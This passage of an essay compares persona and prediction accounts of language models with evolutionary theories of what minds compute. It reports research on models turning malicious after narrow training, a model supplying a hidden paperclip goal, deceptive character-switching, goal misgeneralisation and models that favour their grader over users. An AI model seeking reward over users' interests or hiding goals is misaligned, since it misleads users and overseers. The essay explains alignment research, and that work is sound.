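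A defender could say that the model was simulating a document, a film review, and that the honest character was only part of it. This is consistent with the essay, where anything in the text can be a simulacrum. But if we choose the simulacrum after reading the output, the account can explain any output, and Turner's complaint is justified. The account makes predictions only if we can identify the character or document beforehand and say what else it would lead to.

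### The assistant as a character

Chat assistants are a better case for such predictions because the same character takes part in every conversation. In 2021 Askell and colleagues at Anthropic made a simple assistant from a base model without training it further. They gave the model fourteen sample conversations with a helpful AI assistant, followed by a new user message, and it wrote the assistant's reply. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *The Void* (2025) that the model had to play a kind of AI that did not yet exist and that the prompt barely described, so it had to fill in the character with whatever its training text suggested, including science fiction. The essay mainly interprets how chat assistants developed and does not test this idea.

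Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), also at Anthropic, collected evidence for a similar view in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, a network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the product behaves. They say it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, even if it makes no sense to attribute them to the network.

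The best evidence Marks and colleagues offer is how models generalise from unusual training. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests. The model also began to say it wanted to harm people or take over the world, though neither was in the training data. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of person would give the answers in the training data. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a beginner's program may well be malicious, and someone who uses those bird names probably lives in the 19th century.

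Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose the network starts with a 98% probability that the Assistant is a careful programmer and 2% that it is malicious. A careful programmer writes insecure code in 1% of answers, and a malicious one in 50%. After one insecure answer, the two possibilities have weights of

- careful: 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098
- malicious: 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

so malice is already slightly the more likely of the two. After a second insecure answer, its probability is about 98%. Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security. A careful programmer would supply it about as often as a malicious one, and the probability of malice would stay near 2%. These numbers are invented, but experiments show the same pattern. When researchers changed the prompts to request insecure code and trained on the same answers, the model did not become broadly misaligned.

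The result with changed prompts also fits a simpler explanation that needs no characters, in which the network only learned to write insecure code when asked. But that explanation doesn't account for the original result, in which training on code changed what the model said about harming people, whereas the persona account explains both results.

Training on statements about a character can have similar effects. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When it was told to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. If the network has a model of the character, facts about the character should affect how it continues the character's lines.

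Researchers have also looked for internal representations of characters. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger when narrow training made the model misaligned, and that also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening or suppressing this pattern made the misaligned behaviour more or less common. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the internal states of several models that separates the Assistant from other characters. It was already present in the models' base versions, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Because the researchers changed behaviour by changing internal states, this is better evidence than a resemblance between the Assistant's style and a human's. But Marks and colleagues caution that patterns which survive from pretraining may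 be the easiest for current methods to find.

They also offer weaker evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Any model trained on human writing might do this, with or without a stable character. In a more specific case, the researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and the model supplied the goal of making paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but it is a standard example in stories about dangerous AI.

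### When the character makes a mistake

Assistants also make errors that no person would. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned correctly that it does, answered that it does not, and then apologised and corrected itself. Marks and colleagues compare such cases to a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not know the boiling point. In the second case the mistake is the author's, and Marks and colleagues think most of the assistants' strange errors are likewise failures of the network to write the character well.

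The persona account has its own standard of error, which is that the network should produce what the Assistant would say. The Assistant, as developers have shaped it, would say that 3 + 5 is 8. In Marr's terms, what the network computes is a particular character's next line, and it computes this because post-training selected that character for being useful. The account therefore combines the objective view's emphasis on likely text with the task view's emphasis on helping the user.

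The drawback is that a defender can attribute any behaviour that doesn't fit to bad writing. Marks and colleagues do name one kind of finding that would count against their view, namely text that serves a purpose other than portraying the character. If a novelist used the numbers in the dialogue to send coded messages, understanding the characters would not help anyone predict the numbers.

### How much of the model is the character

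Marks and colleagues leave open whether the character explains everything an assistant does, and they describe a range of views about what else might be present. On the operating-system view, at one end, the network has no aims and runs the Assistant as the laws of physics "run" a person. On the view at the other end, the network is an alien agent that uses the Assistant as a mask. People usually draw this agent as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories. On the router view, which falls between these two, training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which character to present.

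A router, which switches between characters, could deceive users even if no character lied. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be sincere in saying he doesn't know, but his answer would still mislead users because the network can also simulate Alice, who does know.

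The accounts assign goals and competences differently:

| Account | Who has the goals | Who has the competences |
|---|---|---|
| Base model as simulator | The character, or nobody if the text is, say, a weather report | The character shows what the part requires, up to the network's limit |
| Base model as predictor | Left open | The network, possibly beyond any author it predicts |
| Role play | The character, as part of the act | The network supplies what the character appears to know |
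| Operating system | The Assistant | The Assistant, within the network's limits |
| Router | The characters, plus a crude aim in the choice between them | The characters, apart from the skill of choosing |
| Shoggoth | The network | The network, which may hide some of them |

Experiments have not yet settled which view is right. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. A base model might do the same, and an agent behind a mask would have had no obvious reason to. But post-training also affects text outside the Assistant's lines. In one test, a user's message said a coin would decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one about poisoning a city's water, and broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message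 with "heads", which meant the preferred task, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

The coin test rules out the idea that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor of text, since preferences about tasks don't affect how a fair coin lands, but it doesn't show that the network has an aim of its own. The Assistant's traits may instead have spread to everything the network writes, or the network may have learned to expect stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants. Marks and colleagues think that such observations do little to decide between the views.

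The character account is least certain when it comes to reinforcement learning. Networks trained by reinforcement learning alone have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without any human games, so they can't have learned to pursue victory by imitating anyone. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect something different in language models. First, post-training may mostly bring out what the base model could already do, which would leave little room for a new agent. Second, a network that can already simulate goal-directed people can easily earn reward by adapting one of those simulations. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands instead of growing new limbs.

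Both reasons are weaker for models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning. The evidence on whether such training adds abilities is mixed, as the studies of repeated attempts showed, and Marks and colleagues cite results on both sides. Language models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining text, but small ones trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. The second reason depends on training that rewards what a helpful person might plausibly say. It would apply less well to a model trained to run hundreds of factories or interpret industrial sensor readings, since no character in the training text does such work.

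In February 2026, Marks and colleagues wrote that the character account had not seemed to get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year. They based this on their impressions from working with the models rather than on measurements, and they expect that much larger amounts of post-training could make the account less useful. Most of their evidence also concerns traits such as malice, honesty and the way a model describes itself. A character's personality can explain why an assistant refuses to help with a poisoning, but it is less clear how personality bears on the way a model finds a proof after thousands of rewarded attempts at similar ones.

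## Evolved minds: inclusive fitness or ecological tasks

Natural selection shaped animal minds by roughly one criterion, the spread of genes, but animals spend their lives on narrower ecological tasks, such as finding food, choosing mates and recognising relatives. Someone describing an evolved mind at Marr's computational level can therefore say that it computes whatever would best spread its owner's genes, or that it solves these tasks. Biologists and psychologists were debating this choice in the 1980s, and some writers on language models now draw on that debate.

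### Hamilton's rule

The simplest measure of fitness is the number of offspring an animal leaves, but this makes it hard to see why an animal would give up offspring to help another. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained that a gene can spread by making an animal help its relatives, because they carry copies of the same genes. Inclusive fitness is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through both its own reproduction and that of its relatives, weighted by relatedness.

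Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, explain how to calculate an animal's inclusive fitness. The calculation starts with the number of the animal's own offspring and removes the effects of help or harm from its particular neighbours. It then adds the animal's effect on each neighbour's number of offspring, multiplied by its relatedness to that neighbour. Removing the neighbours' effects prevents double counting. If a bird's help allows its sister to raise an extra chick, that chick counts towards the helper's inclusive fitness and not the sister's.

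Relatedness, r, is a measure of genetic similarity. On the definition that Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, use, an animal has a relatedness of 1 to itself and 0 to a random member of the population. The figure is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Suppose that helping costs the helper c offspring and gives the recipient b extra offspring. Hamilton's rule is that selection favours the help when

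r × b > c.

If helping leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the relative with three more, the left side is 1.5 for a full sibling, 0.75 for a half-sibling and about 0.38 for a cousin. A gene for this help would spread if the help went to full siblings, but not if it went to half-siblings or cousins. The rule doesn't specify how an animal could tell these relatives apart.

### Fitness as the why

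Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, argued that researchers who went straight from evolutionary theory to behaviour had left out the mechanisms in between. Selection preserves the teeth, enzymes and stomachs that digest food, but it can't act on digestion directly. In the same way, it preserves mechanisms that process information, and these produce behaviour.

Cosmides and Tooby recommended Marr's method for finding out what these mechanisms compute. Marr based his theory of vision on facts about the world, and Cosmides and Tooby argued that natural selection provides the same kind of facts for social behaviour. For example, a mechanism for helping relatives could not have spread if it regularly broke Hamilton's rule.

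They did not regard the rule as a complete computational theory, because it only defines which behaviour is adaptive. The theorist still has to work out what an animal must compute to behave that way. The animal needs to identify its relatives, tell close ones from distant ones, estimate the costs and benefits of helping, and combine all this into a decision. The account leaves the algorithm open, as Marr required, since different species can do this in different ways. One may compare smells, while another may learn early in life which animals to treat as family.

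On this account, the ecological task describes what an evolved mind computes, and fitness explains why it computes that. Similarly, a cash register computes sums, and fairness to shoppers explains why it should add, even though the register has no measure of fairness.

### Why an animal can't compute fitness itself

One could still suppose that the mind has a single rule, "do whatever maximises your inclusive fitness", and works out everything else from that. Cosmides and Tooby found that many biologists and anthropologists implicitly assumed something like this. Their argument against it runs as follows:

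1. To choose actions by their effect on fitness, an animal needs something observable that indicates which action was better.
2. Fitness depends on later generations. Even a rough measure, the number of grandchildren at the end of one's life, comes too late to guide a choice today.
3. An animal lives only once, and countless events affect how many grandchildren it has, so it can't tell which of its choices made the difference.
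4. What promotes fitness differs from one area of life to another, so no earlier sign of success works in all of them.
5. An animal with only the general rule would therefore have nothing to guide it.
6. Animals that behave adaptively must have mechanisms specialised for particular problems, with some knowledge of each problem built in.

Their main example is the choice between eating fruit and eating faeces. Someone who eats fruit and has six grandchildren doesn't know how many the other diet would have produced. Watching other people is little better, because their lives differ in many other ways and the result takes two generations to appear. Avoiding whatever smells bad would work, but nothing smells bad in itself. Faeces attract dung flies, so a person who finds the smell disgusting already has built-in knowledge about food.

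Relatives illustrate the fourth premise. An animal should avoid close relatives as mates, help them when the benefit is large enough, turn to them first when it needs help, and keep away from them when it has a contagious disease. A rule to always approach relatives or always avoid them would sometimes be wrong. The general rule also doesn't specify which actions to consider. When a tiger charges, someone with only that rule would have to work out how many grandchildren would follow from running away, doing a cartwheel or singing a song.

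The first five steps are convincing. The sixth is weaker, because a general learning mechanism could work with a few built-in signals, such as pain, sweetness and warmth, without a separate mechanism for each problem. Cosmides and Tooby would count these signals as specialised knowledge. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a mind has a handful of signals and one general learner or dozens of separate mechanisms, neither of which would compute fitness.

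### Recognising a sibling

Relatedness is also invisible, so an animal that helps its siblings has to identify them by something it can observe. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that people use two cues that would have been reliable among hunter-gatherers. A child who sees its mother caring for a newborn can be fairly sure that the baby is its sibling. A younger child wasn't alive to see its mother care for an older sibling as a newborn, so it has to rely on how long the two have lived together while their parents looked after them.

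On their hypothesis, the mind combines the cues into one number for each familiar person, the kinship index, which affects both willingness to help that person and aversion to sex with them. Time spent living together should therefore affect both helping and sexual aversion when the first cue is missing, and affect both much less when it is present.

Over 600 people completed questionnaires. The researchers could not ethically assign children to families, so they relied on existing differences. In one study, 154 people aged 16 to 21 answered questions about their siblings, giving 287 sibling pairs. For each sibling, participants reported how many favours they had done in the past month and rated from 0 to 6 how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Other participants ranked 19 acts, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister, by how wrong they were, or rated their disgust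 at imagined sexual acts with their own sibling.

When the first cue was absent, people who had lived with a sibling for longer were more altruistic towards that sibling, more disgusted by the idea of sex with them and more opposed to incest between other siblings. When the cue was present, time together predicted none of these. Both cues are available only to older siblings, so their answers show how the cues compare:

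| Older sibling's response | Cue | Correlation | Correlation after allowing for the other cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Mother with newborn | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Altruism | Time living together | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Moral opposition to incest | Mother with newborn | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Moral opposition to incest | Time living together | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Time together seems to predict these responses in older siblings mainly because it correlates with having been present since the younger sibling's birth. The altruism figures come from 128 pairs, but those for moral opposition come from only 30 people. With a correlation of 0.32, the cue accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in altruism.

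Lieberman and colleagues considered whether time together just reflects a stable or traditional family. If so, years spent with a same-sex sibling should also predict opposition to incest, but the correlation was −0.01. Time together also predicted the responses better than beliefs about genetic relatedness did. Even when people knew that a sibling was adopted or a step-sibling, living together longer was associated with more altruism and more aversion. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* (2020) likewise reports that living together influenced sibling relations more than genetic relatedness did.

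The evidence is correlational, and it is also indirect. Lieberman and colleagues inferred the first cue from two answers, that the pair had lived together since the younger one's birth and that the older one was certain they had the same mother. They had no record of what the older child saw. Their case for a single kinship index is also an inference. They argue that if the two cues acted separately on helping and on sexual aversion, their effects should be additive, and they were not. This suggests that something combines the cues first, but two separate mechanisms that each combined them in the same way would produce the same results.

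This ability can be described in three ways. Selection favoured it for its effect on inclusive fitness. Its task is to estimate relatedness. If the hypothesis is right, the function it computes takes a history of family life as input and returns a number, the kinship index. For step-siblings raised together, a high index is a correct output of the function but a wrong estimate of relatedness, much as a fly's visual system can work normally while the fly chases a falling leaf.

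### Two kinds of explanation

Biologists distinguish proximate explanations of behaviour, which describe what happens inside the animal, from ultimate explanations, which describe why selection favoured the behaviour. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of worker honeybees that eat eggs laid by other workers. In an ultimate explanation, biologists can say that a worker "wants" the colony to raise the queen's offspring instead. This would be false as a proximate explanation, because the bee is only responding to hormones.

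Even behaviour that looks intelligent can have a simple proximate cause. Portia spiders take long detours to reach their prey, sometimes losing sight of it on the way, and appear to plan the route by scanning the ground first. In experiments, the spiders followed a rule of thumb based on whether they could see horizontal lines. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day to keep the light level steady. Okasha thinks selection probably favoured this movement because light level is correlated with something else that benefits the plankton, such as safety from predators.

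A computational-level account draws on both kinds of explanation. "Estimate relatedness" describes what a mechanism inside the animal does, while Hamilton's rule explains why an animal that helps its relatives should have such a mechanism. "Maximise inclusive fitness" is only an ultimate explanation, so it is misleading to read it as a description of what the brain computes.

### Organisms as fitness maximisers

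Many biologists do very well without studying the mechanisms at all. Behavioural ecologists often assume that an animal acts as if it were maximising its fitness, calculate the best behaviour and compare it with what the animal does. Suppose that each chick in a nest of n has a chance of surviving of 1 − 0.1n, because more chicks means less food for each. The expected number of survivors is

n × (1 − 0.1n),

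which is 2.4 for four eggs, 2.5 for five and 2.4 for six. The model predicts five eggs, whatever mechanism makes the bird stop laying. Levin and Grafen point out that researchers can often test such predictions without knowing anything about the genes involved. For social behaviour they need only the effects on offspring and the relatedness of the animals.

This is the biological counterpart of the objective view, since it also predicts behaviour from the criterion that shaped the system. Its success shows that inclusive fitness can predict behaviour well even though no animal computes it. Cosmides and Tooby accept that it gives approximate predictions, but they expect an account of the mechanism to be more exact. For example, Hamilton's rule alone predicts that people will help step-siblings less than full siblings, while the kin-detection account predicts that how much they help a step-sibling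 will depend on how long the two have lived together.

Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, set out to justify the assumption that organisms act as maximisers. The argument connects two pieces of mathematics. The first is the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the frequency of a gene:

w̄ × Δp̄ = Cov(p, w) + E(w × Δp).

Here p is the frequency of the gene within an individual, and p̄ is its average over the population. In the simplest case, w is an individual's number of offspring and w̄ is the average. The last term is zero if offspring inherit the gene unchanged. Suppose that two of four individuals carry the gene and have three offspring each, while the other two have one each. The covariance is the average of p × w minus the product of p̄ and w̄, which is 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. Dividing this by w̄, which is 2, gives a change of 0.25,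 so the gene's frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

The second piece is an optimisation problem stated without reference to genes or populations. The problem is to find the fittest of a given set of phenotypes (the bodies and behaviours an organism could have). If no gene is changing in frequency, and no available alternative phenotype would spread after one individual adopted it, then every individual already has the best phenotype available. Grafen admits that this result is obvious in the simplest case. He proves it formally to show which assumptions need changing when the model includes complications such as uncertainty.

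The result answers the objection that selection doesn't maximise anything. Many concluded this after mathematical biologists showed that the average fitness of a population can fall under selection. Grafen replies that biologists who speak of maximising fitness are comparing the phenotypes open to an individual, not successive states of a population. The result does not, however, establish that a population will ever reach the state it describes. Okasha and Paternotte, in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, agree that biology needs a formal account of design but note that one could question whether optimisation problems provide it.

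Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* examines when biologists can legitimately treat an organism as an agent that pursues fitness. According to Robert A. Wilson's review of the book, Okasha concludes that no general theorem justifies this assumption, so biologists have to support it with evidence from particular cases. He also requires "unity of purpose", which means that an organism's traits evolved because they contribute to the same overall goal. This usually holds, but a biologist who assumed it in every case would misunderstand the exceptions. Some male fruit flies carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy sperm carrying a Y chromosome. The flies produce far fewer sperm, but the X chromosome gets into more of the offspring. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass each evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the fluke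 complete its life cycle but does nothing for the ant.

Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, since people also have conflicting aims and we still treat them as agents. That seems right, and it means we can use Okasha's condition to judge how useful the agent concept will be in a given case. Many biologists need no more than that from the concept, which they treat as a research tool, as Gardner (2019) describes it in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*.

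Biologists disagree even about which quantity organisms act as if they were maximising. If two animals hunting together catch more than twice as much as one alone, it is unclear how much of the extra food to credit to each, so inclusive fitness has no obvious value. Levin and Grafen accept this difficulty but consider inclusive fitness a very useful approximation. Other biologists have recently proposed replacing it with "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the effects an animal receives from others. In November 2026 Wild and West replied that the new measure does not by itself predict the direction of selection, and that crediting an animal with both the help it gives and the help it receives exaggerates the advantage of helping.

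### Doubts about reading tasks off selection

Cosmides and Tooby's method assumes that a theorist can identify the problem that selection shaped a mechanism to solve. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned that many traits did not evolve to solve any problem. They compared these traits to spandrels, the tapering spaces that appear wherever a builder sets a dome on arches. Spandrels are a by-product of the building's construction, though artists decorated some so well that the building might seem to exist for their sake.

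Selection can hardly have shaped a mechanism for reading, since writing is only about five thousand years old and most people could not read until recently. Yet reading has its own standard of correctness, and one can give a computational-level account of it. An ability can therefore have a task that selection did not shape it for. This supports the task view in general, but not the method of finding tasks by studying evolution.

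Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, distinguishes the methodological choice to study traits that look designed from the empirical claim that selection usually produces nearly optimal traits. Critics often confuse the two. Birch doubts the empirical claim because the outcome also depends on chance, genetics and how stable the environment is.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a different problem. Several descriptions of a mechanism's task may fit its history equally well, even when selection clearly shaped it. In a pond where all small dark moving things are flies, a frog that snaps at small dark moving things gains exactly as much as a frog that snaps at flies. Fodor concluded that selection alone can't determine whether the mechanism is for catching flies or for catching small dark moving things. The same problem affects kin detection. Among hunter-gatherers, "the babies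 my mother cared for" and "my siblings through my mother" would have been almost the same people, so selection favoured detecting one as much as detecting the other.

A defender can reply that only one of the descriptions explains why the mechanism was useful. Helping siblings spreads a person's genes because siblings share them, whereas being cared for by the same mother matters only as a sign of shared genes. Hamilton's rule includes relatedness, r, but has no term for mothers or newborns. This reply works well for siblings, where biologists have a precise theory of the benefit, but it helps much less with an ability such as enjoying music, where nobody knows what the benefit was or whether there was one.

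### The comparison with language models

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also criticise the claim that language models are "just" next-token predictors by comparing it to the gene's-eye view of evolution, on which genes are the only units that selection acts on. That view neglects how genes work together in a genome and how organisms develop. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, such as organisms, whose dealings with the world determine which replicators succeed. Similarly, Grzankowski and colleagues say, a model builds sentences and paragraphs by predicting the next token, but explaining what it has learned also requires describing the larger structures that the tokens fit into.

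They add that learning from reward resembles selection mathematically. If a learner raises the weight of each response in proportion to its success, the weights change like the shares of competing types in a population:

new share = old share × fitness / average fitness.

A type's share of the population after one generation is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. If two types start with equal shares and have fitnesses of 2 and 1, their shares are 2/3 and 1/3 after one generation, and 4/5 and 1/5 after two. The formula for the optimal model under a penalised reward has the same form, with the base model's probability p(x) as the old share, exp(r(x)/β) as the fitness and Z as the average fitness.

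This resemblance holds for reinforcement learning, but pretraining makes calculated changes to a single network, whereas selection acts on random variation among many organisms. The analogy between tokens and genes is also loose. Genes help build the organism that carries them, while tokens are a network's input and output. A gene that kills sperm can spread at the organism's expense, but a token has no way to gain at the expense of its paragraph. The comparison supports the claim that a description at one level can leave out important structure at another, but it doesn't show which level Marr's question is about.

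Scott Alexander compares evolution with next-token training more directly in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution shaped people's brains for survival and reproduction, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about either, and a monk can use such a brain to choose celibacy. He argues that the same holds for a network trained to predict tokens.

Alexander then points out that this simple version is "slightly off", because it compares an outer process with an inner one. Evolution gave people ways of learning from experience. According to a theory called predictive coding, the most powerful of these adjusts the brain so that it better predicts what the senses will report next. AI companies likewise gave language models a way of learning. The corrected comparison has three levels:

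| | Human | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, for survival and reproduction | Companies designing models, for profit |
| Inner process | Learning to predict sensory input | Learning to predict the next token |
| What results | Knowledge and methods, such as steps in arithmetic | Internal representations and methods |

### Where the comparison fails

This correction limits what the biological debate can contribute. Cosmides and Tooby's argument is about the outer process. If companies' profit is the counterpart of fitness, the argument shows only that a language model doesn't compute profit, which is not in dispute. To count against the objective view, the argument would have to apply to the token loss, but its main premises are false in that case.

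Pretraining gives a network feedback on every token, whereas an animal gets no usable feedback on its fitness during its lifetime. The training software can also calculate how a small change to each weight would have affected the loss, without comparing two parallel lives. A nat of loss counts equally whether the text is a recipe or a proof, but an animal has no such common measure of its success at feeding and mating.

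The two criteria also differ in how we know them. Developers wrote the loss down before training began, whereas biologists had to work out what selection favours and still disagree about how to define inclusive fitness. The loss is also a simple function of the probabilities a language model produces, but a kinship index isn't so directly related to the number of an animal's descendants. So we shouldn't infer from the biological case that prediction can't be what a language model computes.

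In 1987 Cosmides and Tooby cited research in artificial intelligence as evidence that a computer can learn almost nothing unless programmers supply a great deal of specialised knowledge. Language models also count against this broader claim, because they have learned to translate, write programs and do mathematics through a general training method, with very little built in about any of these subjects. Cosmides and Tooby did allow that trial and error can work when a system already has a good model of its subject and a definition of error. A language model's loss provides the definition of error, and much of the specialised knowledge comes from the training text, which people with evolved minds wrote. The case for specialised mechanisms in animals may still be sound, since animals have far less time to learn and their mistakes can kill them.

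The comparison does hold in one respect, because a finished model and an animal both rely on mechanisms that worked in past conditions. The model receives no loss when it answers a user, just as the animal receives no report on its fitness. A person raised with a step-sibling and a model given an unusual cipher can both be misled by a cue that used to be reliable.

Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection than pretraining is. The reward may arrive only after thousands of tokens, and when a long solution fails, the reward alone doesn't show which step was wrong. Similarly, an animal can't tell which of its choices left it with fewer grandchildren. But a developer can compare several attempts at the same problem, while an animal can't repeat its life to compare the results.

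## What each answer implies about goals

The word "goal" has several senses, including the quantity that training improved and something the model wants. People often switch from the first to the second when they infer what a language model wants from how its developers trained it. They say that a base model wants to predict text, and that reinforcement learning makes a model want reward. The objective view seems to support these claims because it explains a model by its goal in the first sense.

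### Three senses of "goal"

The goal of a computation, in Marr's sense, is the result that counts as correct. A cash register's goal is the correct total, even though the register has no preference for correct totals over wrong ones.

A selection target is the quantity that determines which versions of a system survive. Natural selection favours inclusive fitness, though no animal computes it. Pretraining selects weights for low loss, and reinforcement learning selects them for high reward.

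An aim is an outcome that a system represents and acts to bring about. Someone driving to a shop for milk will turn round if they hear that the shop has sold out, because the drive was only a means of getting milk. A system with an aim likewise changes its behaviour when its beliefs about how to achieve the aim change.

The inference from training to wanting runs as follows:

1. Training selected the model's weights for earning reward.
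2. So reward is the model's goal.
3. A system with a goal looks for ways to achieve it, including new ones.
4. So the model will look for new ways to get reward.

The second step follows from the first only if "goal" means a selection target, but the third is true only if it means an aim. The argument therefore needs another premise, that selecting a system for something makes the system aim at it. This is an empirical claim that may be true of only some models. The claim is less plausible for prediction, because pretraining gives a base model no incentive to make text easier to predict.

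### The objective used in training and the objective learned

Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard terms for this gap in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser that searches for weights that score well on what they call the base objective. The network it finds may also be an optimiser with its own objective, which they call the mesa-objective.

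The two objectives can differ because training only tests what a network does on the training inputs. A chess network trained to win might search for moves that capture the most pieces, if capturing pieces had nearly always won its training games. Many networks may not search for anything, and those networks have no mesa-objective.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) showed a related gap using CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They rewarded an agent for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to play well, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not determine which one the agent learned.

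In the experiment, this agent's behaviour no longer followed the coin. A simple habit of moving right and avoiding obstacles would produce much the same runs, so the experiment does not show that the agent represented the end of the level as something to reach, although people often say that reaching it was the agent's goal.

The CoinRun experiment used a small agent trained on one game. Brown and Young (2026) have since studied the problem more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They note that agents often pursue unintended goals outside their training environments, and that nobody has a principled way to predict these goals from an agent's training history. They trained agents on one or more tasks in turn, using over 100 different training sequences, and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

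### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* rejects the inference from reward to wanting reward. Much of its argument rests on where reward enters the calculation. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the change to the weights after a response x is

η × (r − r̄) × ∇ ln q(x).

Here q(x) is the probability the network gave to the response, and ∇ ln q(x) is the direction to move the weights to make that response more likely. The reward is r, the average reward is r̄, and η is a small constant. The reward therefore determines how far the weights move and whether the response becomes more or less likely. It is not an input to the network, which has already finished responding.

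Each update strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded response. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations behind that behaviour are probably about rubbish and bins, so pressing the button strengthens those. The robot could get more reward by pressing the button itself, but it has never done so, so no update has strengthened that behaviour. If the robot cares about tidy rooms, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so might change what it cares about.

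This shows that a system can earn a lot of reward without aiming at it, but it doesn't rule out systems that do aim at reward, and Turner did not claim that it did. A language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning and may be able to work out how someone will score its answer. If thinking about the scoring leads to better scores, training will strengthen that habit like any other. The model can do this without receiving the reward as an input, just as a student can write for an examiner without seeing the marks.

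"Seeking reward" can mean several things. A commenter on the essay *Physics of RL* imagines a health assistant rewarded according to its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The assistant might try to take control of the reward signal, try to improve the three measurements and force the user to exercise, or try to improve the user's health, as its designers intended. The essay's author replied that the relevant distinction is whether the system thinks about the grading process and optimises for it, since a system can take well-rewarded actions without doing so.

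### Giving a model conflicting beliefs about its grader

A model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This definition is close to that of an aim, because it depends on how behaviour changes with belief.

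The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. They then trained two copies of the same model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The choices were mostly trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. If R is how often a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure is

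logit R(grader prefers double) − logit R(grader prefers single),

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers had to change both preferences together because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, the models assumed that other parties shared it. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was told that European law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership must want it too. To check the revised method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the user and one the company's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, although the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

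They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, which used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, models from later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become better at absorbing documents or more willing to act on them. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming exercises and smaller or uncertain on some other tasks.

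A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but could complete its assignment only by using it. The documents said either that the grader wanted the task done at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse.

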